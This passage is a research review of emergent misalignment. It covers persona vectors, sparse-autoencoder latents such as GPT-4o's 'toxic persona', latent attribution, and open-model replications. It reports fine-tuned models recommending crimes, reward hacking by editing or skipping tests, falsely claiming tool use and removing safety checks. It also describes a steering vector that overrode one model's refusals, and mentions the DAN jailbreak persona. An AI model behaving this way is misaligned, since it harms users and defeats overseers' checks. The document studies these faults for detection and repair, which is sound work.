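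Other measurements suggest that the geometry of trait vectors also causes problems when they are combined. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that the vectors differ in length, so the longest can dominate a sum. It also reports a similarity of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", which partly cancel each other, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic", which reinforce each other. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) likewise concludes that the traits are coupled enough to limit independent control.

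*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making the Big Five directions orthogonal, which removes all overlap between them, substantially weakened steering. The overlap was evidently part of what made the vectors work. By contrast, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly orthogonal trait directions, so the angles seem to depend on how researchers build the vectors. Even with these directions, an explicit personality cue in the prompt consistently overrode the steering.

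Addition is best seen as an approximation that can work for moderate pushes along directions with little overlap. If a fine-tuned model's activations have moved along the "careless" direction, they will usually have moved along "outgoing" and "nervous" too. Because these directions overlap, three shifted readings may reflect a single change.

### From prompts to fine-tuning

The role and trait contrasts above compare prompts within a single, fixed model. They can locate a direction for evil or for the Assistant, but they don't show how further training would move the model along it. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect shifts caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent them. Both uses depend on a vector extracted from the original model keeping its meaning as training changes the parameters. That could fail, since a trait's direction may change with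 the active persona.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that a model can have a direction for a trait even when it refuses to express that trait. They tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the model refused to produce evil answers, so they had no activations from such answers to average. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available version that someone had fine-tuned to comply with unethical requests, then added it to the original model's activations. The original model's evil score rose to as much as 61.6 out of 100, though scores varied widely between answers. When the model still refused, it did so after changing course partway through its written reasoning.

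Even without the fine-tuning, the original model's later layers turned the vector into evil text. The fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing direction easier to elicit rather than creating it. There was no random vector for comparison, so adding a large enough vector in many directions might also have disrupted the refusals. Either way, a model's refusal to play a persona when prompted is poor evidence that it has no usable direction for that persona.

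## Sparse autoencoder comparisons of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Extracting a persona vector requires a researcher to name the trait beforehand. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with copies of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made malicious, and used a sparse autoencoder to search for what had changed inside them. They released the study in June 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

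### Bad advice in eight subjects

To test whether the result depended on insecure code, which is an unusual dataset, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one health example, a user gets nosebleeds after using the sauna. The correct answer recommends a saline spray and seeing a doctor, and the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body adapts. The subtly wrong answer suggests taking a daily low-dose aspirin before each visit to thin the blood, which sounds medical but would make the bleeding worse.

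The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each dataset, and on secure and insecure code. They then gave every copy 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. GPT-4o graded how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers graded 4 or 5 as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, they sampled another. Their rubric was stricter than the original one. If a question invited a wish for power, an answer expressing that wish counted as misaligned only if it also endorsed harm.

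All the wrong-advice datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. The correct versions of the datasets didn't cause broad misalignment. After training on wrong car advice, the model's first three ideas for quick money were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the misalignment isn't simply the loss of a trained habit of refusing.

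### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active at any token. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pre-training text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. They applied the same SAE to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. Because the SAE was trained only on the base model, it would have no latent for a wholly new concept created by fine-tuning, and the change would show up only as a mixture of existing latents.

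The search had four steps. In the first, the researchers compared each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning, using the same 44 prompts for both models and leaving out the system message. They averaged each latent's increase over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, then numbered the latents from the largest average increase (#1) to the smallest.

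In the second step, they took the 1,000 latents whose activations had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. In the third step, they took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. They kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and chose it separately for each latent because some latents garble the text at lower strengths than others. The final set was the ten latents with the highest misalignment scores under this limit.

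Wang and colleagues interpreted the latents only in the fourth step. With help from OpenAI's o3 model, they read the web pages and real chat conversations that activated each latent most strongly. They also listed the vocabulary tokens whose output vectors were closest to the latent's direction. The table ranks the ten latents by how strongly they can steer GPT-4o towards misalignment.

| Latent (rank by rise on the 44 prompts) | Label | Rank by rise on the training data |
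|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

The table includes none of the nine latents whose activation rose more than that of #10, but it does include one that ranked only 573rd by that measure. A large rise in activation is evidently a poor guide to which latents cause the behaviour, and identifying them depended mostly on the steering step.

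The right-hand column comes from a second ranking, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the 44 prompts with 100 examples from each model's own training data to test whether the method needs prompts already known to expose the fault. The ranking step did not need them in this case, since the four latents with the strongest effects stayed in the top 100, few enough for a person to read through. Testing which of them cause misbehaviour still requires a way to measure it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the ranking to open-weight models, taking the 200 latents that rise most and the 200 that fall most.

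### The toxic persona latent

The web pages that most activate latent #10 mostly contain quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI's summary for general readers includes a wartime transcript of German airmen laughing about an attack on a crowded market square, and fan fiction in which a character schemes to force someone into marriage. The tokens closest to the latent's direction include "killing", "executions" and "assault". When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent, the model answered like a comically evil character, asking for "unlimited control over the lives of all people" when offered one wish.

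The researchers call the latent a persona feature because they think it represents a character with consistent traits rather than any one trait. For part of their evidence, they took 15,000 real jailbreak prompts written by people and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model identify the prompts that assign a persona. The latent's peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random persona jailbreak would score above a random instruction 96% of the time. It distinguished persona jailbreaks from those that used other tricks, such as a pretence of historical research, with an AUROC of 0.93.

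In this test, the judge was asked to pick out personas that were "atypical and transgressive", and the comparison groups did not include prompts that assign a harmless character, such as a pirate or a chef. The latent might therefore track transgressive speech in general, which detailed persona jailbreaks contain a lot of, rather than a character who speaks that way.

Three of the next most effective latents concern sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of mock advice, such as a guide for executives on fostering a hostile workplace. Latent #31 is most active on descriptions of someone else's sarcasm, and #55 on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. In chat data, all three are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic, so Wang and colleagues call them sarcastic persona latents. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents, but not duplicates.

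The sarcasm latents suggest that the training data can be read as sarcastic as well as evil. A writer who tells people with nosebleeds to spend more time in the sauna could be malicious or joking. Pre-training text contains plenty of terrible advice written as a joke, and a model trained to give terrible advice may draw on it.

### What steering and training loss show about cause

When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and more so as they increased the steering strength. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. All ten latents had both effects to some extent, with incoherence held to 10% in each case.

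According to OpenAI's summary, subtracting the direction removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice. Either the legal model had some other source of misaligned answers, or the incoherence limit stopped the researchers from steering hard enough.

Steering a finished model also doesn't explain why training on bad advice would raise the latent's activation. Wang and colleagues therefore steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured its loss on each training dataset, which is lower when the model gives the dataset's answers a higher probability. Steering lowered the loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Since training lowers the loss, strengthening this latent is one change that training on wrong advice would favour.

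That supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment. During pre-training, the model learns many personas, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the malicious ones because they make bad advice more probable, and the model then shows their other behaviour too. The loss measurement shows that amplifying these personas could have lowered the loss during fine-tuning. Many other changes to the model would also have lowered it, so the measurement doesn't show that fine-tuning worked this way.

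### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

In the main comparison, the rise in latent #10's activation separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones without error. Wang and colleagues could often separate them using activations on just one of the 44 prompts, though unrelated everyday instructions worked less well. The perfect score is somewhat weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen the latent using nine of the misaligned models in the same comparison.

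The latent is also much better at showing whether a model is misaligned than at showing how it misbehaves. Wang and colleagues used 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour to build a "misalignment profile" for each model. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd answers than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

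Steering GPT-4o with single latents also gave distinct behavioral profiles. The toxic persona latent (#10) led it to recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate on factual questions, while the sarcasm and satire latent (#31) did reduce its accuracy. None of the fine-tuned models matched the profile of any single latent, which suggests that fine-tuning did not simply switch on the toxic persona.

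A combination of latents might do better. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate two of the sarcasm latents, #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent, #249. Steering with latent #55 produces absurd answers most readily, and the models in which it was most active also gave more of them. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive and say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour.

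### Small amounts of bad data

A developer is more likely to have a few bad examples in a large dataset than a dataset made up entirely of them. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared when 75% of the examples were bad, and it was mild. The toxic persona latent's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of either dataset was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

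They propose using such latents as an early-warning system that would monitor a model's internals during training and detect misalignment before any test of its answers could. A later finding makes it less clear which misaligned behavior the warning would precede. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python string, as in a coding task. Some misalignment appeared under that prompt even when insecure code made up just 5% of the data.

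Their mixtures contained chat data, whereas Wang and colleagues used secure code, so the two results may not be comparable. But they suggest that a model at the 5% mark can already be misaligned in settings the 44 prompts don't cover. In that case the latent would detect existing misalignment more sensitively than the prompts do, which is arguably more useful than predicting future misalignment.

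A model trained to cheat also had a raised latent despite a clean test score. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, in which coding answers passed their tests dishonestly by editing the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent #10 was more active than in a control model trained on honest answers and less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

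On other tests, the cheating model was more likely than its control to claim it had used tools it didn't have, remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal, and make up facts about events after its training data ended. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search using these tests, they found two more latents, which they label "deception" and "description of crimes". Steering with the toxic persona latent increased the removal of safety checks and the invented facts but not the false claims about tools, so that latent explains only part of the cheating model's behavior.

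Latent #10 can also stay low when answers look misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written answers, including good ones, sometimes made GPT-4o's output garbled and apparently misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps. Latent #10 barely rose in these models, so a monitor built on it would have missed the change. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of the remaining answers were misaligned, and they concluded this was probably a different effect.

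### Personas in the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives evidence about personas that doesn't depend on an SAE. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. This also produced emergent misalignment in many cases, and the effect was stronger in a version trained without safety data. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

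Before this training, o3-mini's chains of thought often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, some referred to other characters. In one, the model planned an answer in a "bad boy" persona. In another, it decided to portray DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak, before listing theft and fraud as ways to make money. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned such personas more often than the original model or those rewarded for good advice. The mentions were still rare, appearing in about 3% to 8% of each model's chains of thought in the data that Wang and colleagues plot.

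These passages fit the persona explanation well, but they come from o3-mini, while the latents come from GPT-4o. They also don't show what happens in the great majority of cases, where the model doesn't describe a persona in its reasoning.

### Re-alignment with about 120 examples

Misalignment of this kind is easy to reverse, at least on the standard test. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers, this time using secure ones. About 120 examples reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. They call this emergent re-alignment.

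The toxic persona latent fell along with the main score, but it did not return to its original level after training on correct health advice. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On the wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their starting level after 180 steps, about five times as long as the main score took to recover. Training on health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour while leaving much of what the model learned from insecure code in place.

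Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness with far more corrective data. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then did well on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the coding data. A quick recovery on 44 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the training has removed the misalignment. Repeating the test with prompts that resemble the bad data would be a better check.

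### Latents that fall, and the assistant persona

The original search covered only latents whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, uses the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice, numbered from #-1 downwards. If these latents had kept the original model well behaved, adding them back should make the misaligned models behave well again.

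Many of them did so, and #-1, which had fallen the most, worked best. Adding its direction brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Each of the other effective latents made the answers less coherent. Of the ten strongest, two are active at the start of answers in question-and-answer text, and several others are active on advice or explanation. The ten also include latents for sad news and for formal legal and financial documents, so not all of them describe a helpful assistant.

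OpenAI labels #-1 the "assistant persona" latent. The web pages that most activate it contain explanations and practical instructions, in a tone close to ChatGPT's. In conversations, it is most active on the final token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active latent. When the model answered the same questions as an assistant and as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. As with the Assistant Axis, the latent could partly reflect register rather than character. Adding it produced "clear, neutral, practical advice", and a model writing in that style is less likely to praise a dictator, regardless of its character.

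The toxic persona latent can both cause and repair misalignment, but many of the latents whose activation fell after fine-tuning can only repair it. Subtracting them from the original GPT-4o had little effect on its misalignment score. OpenAI concludes that misaligned persona latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it.

The difference makes sense if a model becomes malicious only when something steers it towards malice. Subtracting the assistant persona moves the model away from its default but not towards any particular alternative, and most of the alternatives aren't malicious. When the researchers subtracted #-1, GPT-4o's answers became "creative, abstract, and whimsical". Llama and Gemma similarly drifted into mystical prose when Lu and colleagues steered them hard away from the Assistant. In a misaligned model, something is already steering it towards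 malice, and adding the assistant persona can override that.

Redundancy could produce the same pattern. If a dozen latents each support helpful behaviour, removing one leaves the others in place, while strengthening one may be enough to restore the behaviour. The experiments steered with one latent at a time, at one fixed strength, so they can't separate these explanations. Subtracting several assistant latents together would help.

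### What made the search easy

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward case of auditing because they knew in advance what was wrong with the models, a judge model could easily recognise the fault, and Betley and colleagues had already supplied prompts that brought it out without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also brief, so a dictionary built for the base model could still describe the fine-tuned model. After longer training, the activations might change so much that a comparison would need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for both models.

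Finally, the training data was narrow and the model's behaviour changed dramatically, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. Full post-training teaches a model many things at once, so thousands of harmless latents would also become more active. A persona latent that ranked tenth after fine-tuning on bad advice might then rank far below the top 1,000, and the steering tests would miss it.

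### Latent attribution

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) replaced the ranking step with one that estimates causal effects directly. The method needs only one model, provided that the model sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't on the same prompt. The researchers sample a bad completion and a good one, then estimate how much each latent contributed to each completion's probability.

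The exact way to find out would be to remove the latent's contribution and see what happens. For a latent with direction d and an activation a at some token of the prompt, this means replacing the projection a·d with its average over many prompts, ā·d, and measuring the change in the loss L. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely completion.) But that requires a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. Attribution approximates the change using the gradient g, which gives the rate at which L changes as the activation changes:

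δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

One backward pass through the network yields g, and g gives an estimate for every latent.

Suppose that an activation's projection onto some latent's direction is 5 and the average is 2. For the bad completion, let the gradient along that direction be −0.1, so that more of the latent lowers the loss. Then

δ = −(−0.1) × (5 − 2) = 0.3

Resetting the projection to its average would raise the loss by about 0.3, which multiplies the probability of the bad completion by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. The good completion follows the same prompt, so the activation is the same and only the gradient differs. If that gradient is +0.05, then δ = −0.05 × 3 = −0.15, so the latent makes the good completion less likely. The latent's score is the difference, 0.3 − (−0.15) = 0.45. In practice, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these scores over all prompt tokens and many pairs of completions.

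A second latent has a projection of 12 and an average of 2, but gradients of only −0.002 and +0.001, so its score is 0.02 − (−0.01) = 0.03. If both latents had a projection of 2 before fine-tuning, a ranking by activation difference would put the second one first, because its projection rose by 10 and the first's by only 3. A latent must be both unusually active and influential to score well under attribution. Changing the second latent would hardly affect which completion the model writes, so attribution ranks it far below the first.

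Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this advantage using 35 pairs of completions from a model trained on inaccurate health information. They compared the 100 latents with the highest attribution scores to the 100 with the largest activation differences. More of the attribution latents could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, where more of the activation changes are unrelated to the unwanted behaviour.

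The approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual projection and the average. If the latent's effect has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero and the formula can miss an important latent, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing still checked their candidates by steering. Like the earlier method, attribution also requires someone to know the fault well enough to sort completions into bad and good.

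The same latent came first in both cases, although malice and excessive agreeableness seem like quite different faults. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also found that steering an aligned model with this latent induced either fault more effectively than any other latent they tested, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable validation. Its closest tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that most activate it are long, emotionally charged political arguments. Steering with it made the model's writing aggressive and incendiary, so they call it the "provocative" latent.

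Unlike the "toxic persona" label, this one describes a way of speaking. An over-the-top style could plausibly turn a mild opinion into a call for violence, and polite agreement into a wholehearted endorsement of a user's mistaken belief. If so, part of the apparent change in character after fine-tuning may be a change in how extreme the model's language is.

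## Replications in open-weight models and the origin of persona features in pre-training

Only OpenAI can read GPT-4o's activations, so other researchers have looked for persona latents in models whose weights are public. Some also come with checkpoints saved throughout pre-training, which lets researchers test Wang and colleagues' assumption that malicious personas are present before fine-tuning.

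### Persona latents in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025) ran a search much like OpenAI's at about the same time. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and trained an SAE with 131,072 latents for each model. They ranked the latents by comparing each one's direction with the change in mean activation from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured at the last token before the answer. They then steered with each of the top 200 latents and recorded how far it moved the model towards the misaligned option in 32 multiple-choice questions.

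The latents resemble those in GPT-4o. In Llama, one is most active on jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil version of DAN, the character that also appeared in o3-mini's chains of thought. Steering with it made the model express a wish for a nuclear meltdown. Another activates on text about gaslighting and coercive relationships. Qwen has a latent for fictional villains such as Sauron and another for sarcasm. When Arditi and Chen set ten such latents to zero at one layer of each model, the misalignment rate fell substantially but not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent.

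Many of the same latents also became more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though the increase was smaller. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very little confidence, that the original chat model may suppress these latents so strongly that any further training weakens the suppression a little. If so, a comparison with the original model alone overstates the effect of the bad advice.

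The choice of SAE also mattered. SAEs trained on pre-training text seemed to yield far fewer misalignment-related latents than SAEs trained on chats. Wang and colleagues' SAE was also trained only on pre-training text, but it had 16 times as many latents, which may have compensated.

### A shared direction for misalignment

Researchers can also compare misaligned models without an SAE. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model's mean activation over its misaligned answers, subtracted its mean over aligned answers, and treated the result as that model's misalignment direction. According to Li and colleagues, models trained on different datasets gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model using a direction taken from another. Bad medical, financial and sports advice have no subject in common,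 so the shared direction might represent the sort of character who would give all three.

These datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a short answer, so Li and colleagues extended the comparison to insecure code and to chat data that they had rewritten as code. They also used a dataset in which the answers express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on this dataset also causes emergent misalignment.

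| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

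Rewriting the tastes as code, without changing their content, lowered their similarity to the medical direction from 0.80 to −0.12. Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the version of OLMo trained on medical advice, and the model became more misaligned. It should have become less misaligned if both datasets had strengthened the same evil character.

This seems inconsistent with the GPT-4o results, where latent #10 became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice. Differences in how strongly the training misaligned the models may explain part of the gap. Switching a dataset to the other format cut misalignment rates by an average of 52.5%, and training on insecure code has little effect on most open models. A direction computed from a barely misaligned model will mostly reflect other differences between its answers, such as whether they contain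 code.

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also share components that produce the misalignment direction. Each attention layer has many heads, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied one head's output at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original's activations moved towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen by chance.

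Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's output. The misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively. These figures come from nine prompts. The method also biases the results somewhat towards agreement, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same set of answers, which the medical model had written.

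Behaviour shows a similar pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in 13 fine-tuned models and reported that most of the variation lay along one shared dimension. A common cause would produce this result, but so could several directions in the activations that all feed into one general tendency to misbehave.

### Four models with matched controls

The fullest replication with SAEs is by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used Arditi and Chen's two models and SAEs, and added two Google models with public SAEs, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each of three subjects (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on sound answers. On the eight standard questions, the 12 harmful fine-tunes had misalignment rates between 16.7%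 and 35.0%, and none of the sound ones exceeded 0.5%.

Vetter and colleagues followed OpenAI's diffing procedure but compared the harmful copy with the sound copy instead of with the original model. This excludes changes that any training on medical conversations would cause, including the general rise that Arditi and Chen noticed.

Most of the 200 latents that rose most in each subject were unrelated to alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or prompt layout. In all four models, though, some concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or role-play. The latents that fell included ones for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Vetter and colleagues read the labels, chose 126 candidates and steered the soundly trained copies with each, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering with 25 of them (20%) induced misalignment.

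| Model | Candidates | Latents that induced misalignment | Strongest latent | Rate with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

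(The last column takes the highest rate from the results for each subject. The study's own summary lists lower maxima for Llama and Qwen.)

The strongest latent in Gemma 3 is the closest match to the toxic persona in GPT-4o. It is most active on attempts to switch the assistant into an uncensored or evil mode, and steering with it makes the model present itself as a harmful assistant with cruel plans, sometimes noting that the plans are hypothetical. Other latents produce different kinds of misalignment. On one prompt, three latents from Gemma 2 produce a megalomaniac's declaration, a lecture on the proper roles of men and women, and a call to mass action.

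Three of Llama's four effective latents and one of Qwen's had already appeared in Arditi and Chen's lists. This overlap is encouraging because the two teams used different training data and ranked the latents in different ways. However, both teams used the same SAEs, and another SAE might divide the same activations differently.

### The random-latent baseline

Steering a model hard enough with any latent might make it say something hostile. To test this, Vetter and colleagues steered three models at several strengths, using 50 random latents for each model from the same pool of 200 that had risen most. The highest misalignment rate under the coherence limit averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the candidates chosen by label. The candidates' averages are low because most of them had no effect. The baseline does not cover Gemma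 3, the source of the 62% result, but a rate that high is very unlikely to be a side effect of steering in general.

The random latents had also become more active during fine-tuning, yet almost none of them caused misalignment. As in GPT-4o, a rise in activation is a poor sign that a latent is responsible. Even among the candidates, the size of the rise did not predict the effect of steering. A latent for sarcastic praise in Gemma 2 ranked fourth or fifth by size of rise in every subject, but steering with it produced a misalignment rate of only 10.4%. One for megalomaniacal declarations ranked between 74th and 330th and produced a rate of about 35%.

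Reading the labels evidently helped a lot in finding latents that induce misalignment. The baseline shows that latents with sinister labels induce it more strongly than other latents whose activation rose during fine-tuning, but it doesn't include equally sinister latents whose activation didn't change. If those induced misalignment just as well, the steering results would show which characters the model can play but would be weak evidence of what the training changed.

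### Steering misaligned models back

Steering the harmful copies back towards good behaviour is better evidence about the training. Subtracting the megalomaniacal latent worked best. In Gemma 2, this reduced the misalignment rate from between 16.7% and 27.5% to below 1% in all three subjects.

Results were less consistent elsewhere. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak persona reduced misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical copy, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal copy. Another Gemma 3 latent, for dystopian science fiction about AI, induced only 4.4% misalignment in the copy trained on sound advice, yet subtracting it brought all three harmful copies below 9%. In Llama and Qwen, no subtraction brought the security copy below 8%. If fine-tuning on different advice always strengthened the same persona, subtracting one latent should reduce misalignment about equally well in every copy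 of a model.

Adding back latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning also reduced misalignment, as it did in GPT-4o. A latent for safety warnings reduced the misalignment rate from 20.7% to 2.5% in the Qwen model fine-tuned on medical data, and one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3% in the corresponding Gemma 2 model. The random-latent baseline tested only whether latents cause misalignment, so it doesn't show how often adding a random latent would reduce it. Part of the reduction could be a change of style, as with GPT-4o's assistant latent.

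### From latents to web pages

Vetter and colleagues ran the models on a million web documents, spread equally over 24 topics, to find out what kind of text these latents correspond to. For each of 23 latents that induced misalignment, they ranked the documents by the latent's mean activation. The documents came from the training corpus of OLMo 3 because the corpora of the four models in the study are not public.

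The documents that activated the latents most were often fan pages about dark characters, first-person accounts of abuse, and blog posts on politics or morals. Latents for villains and domination activated mostly on a few topics. Those for sarcasm activated across subjects that shared only a mocking tone, and for some latents no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents. Much of what the latents track therefore seems to be writing style, and the text that activates them need not be harmful.

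Vetter and colleagues then tested whether this material could cause misalignment. For each of three latents, they selected up to 1,000 documents that strongly activated it, had a model write a user's question to fit each document, and removed web clutter while keeping the human author's content and tone. In a synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also processed random documents in both ways. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples and the same training settings.

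| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, chosen by latent | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written, random | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic, from documents chosen by latent | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic, from random documents | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. Gentler training kept the answers coherent but produced almost no misalignment, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 and Llama. Synthetic pairs caused coherent misalignment, although less than the harmful advice had. They also worked across models, with pairs built from documents that activated Gemma 3's jailbreak persona giving Gemma 2 a misalignment rate of up to 10.8%.

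Across the two Gemma models and two training settings, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on synthetic pairs from the chosen documents, compared with 2.3% after training on pairs from random ones. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the chosen content accounts for most of the effect. This holds for Gemma 3, where it adds 6.5 of the 10.4 points in the table, but not for Gemma 2, where it adds 2.5 of 6.3 under the same settings. Each rate comes from one training run and eight questions, so the split is rough.

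In an earlier test with the raw documents, fine-tuning on each latent's top 1,000 documents raised the intended latent in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 latents that rose most. But the models did not become coherently misaligned. Instead, they tended to produce text that looked like a web page. A latent can therefore rise without the assistant taking on the persona it is supposed to represent, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the persona account.

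Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently because they already sound like an assistant. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing matters more. They know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data caused emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. Because people wrote these answers, model-written phrasing can't be necessary for the effect, which suggests that the question-and-answer format matters. But since the upvoted answers also caused misalignment, some of the change may come from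 disrupting the assistant's usual style, as human-written answers seem to have done in GPT-4o.

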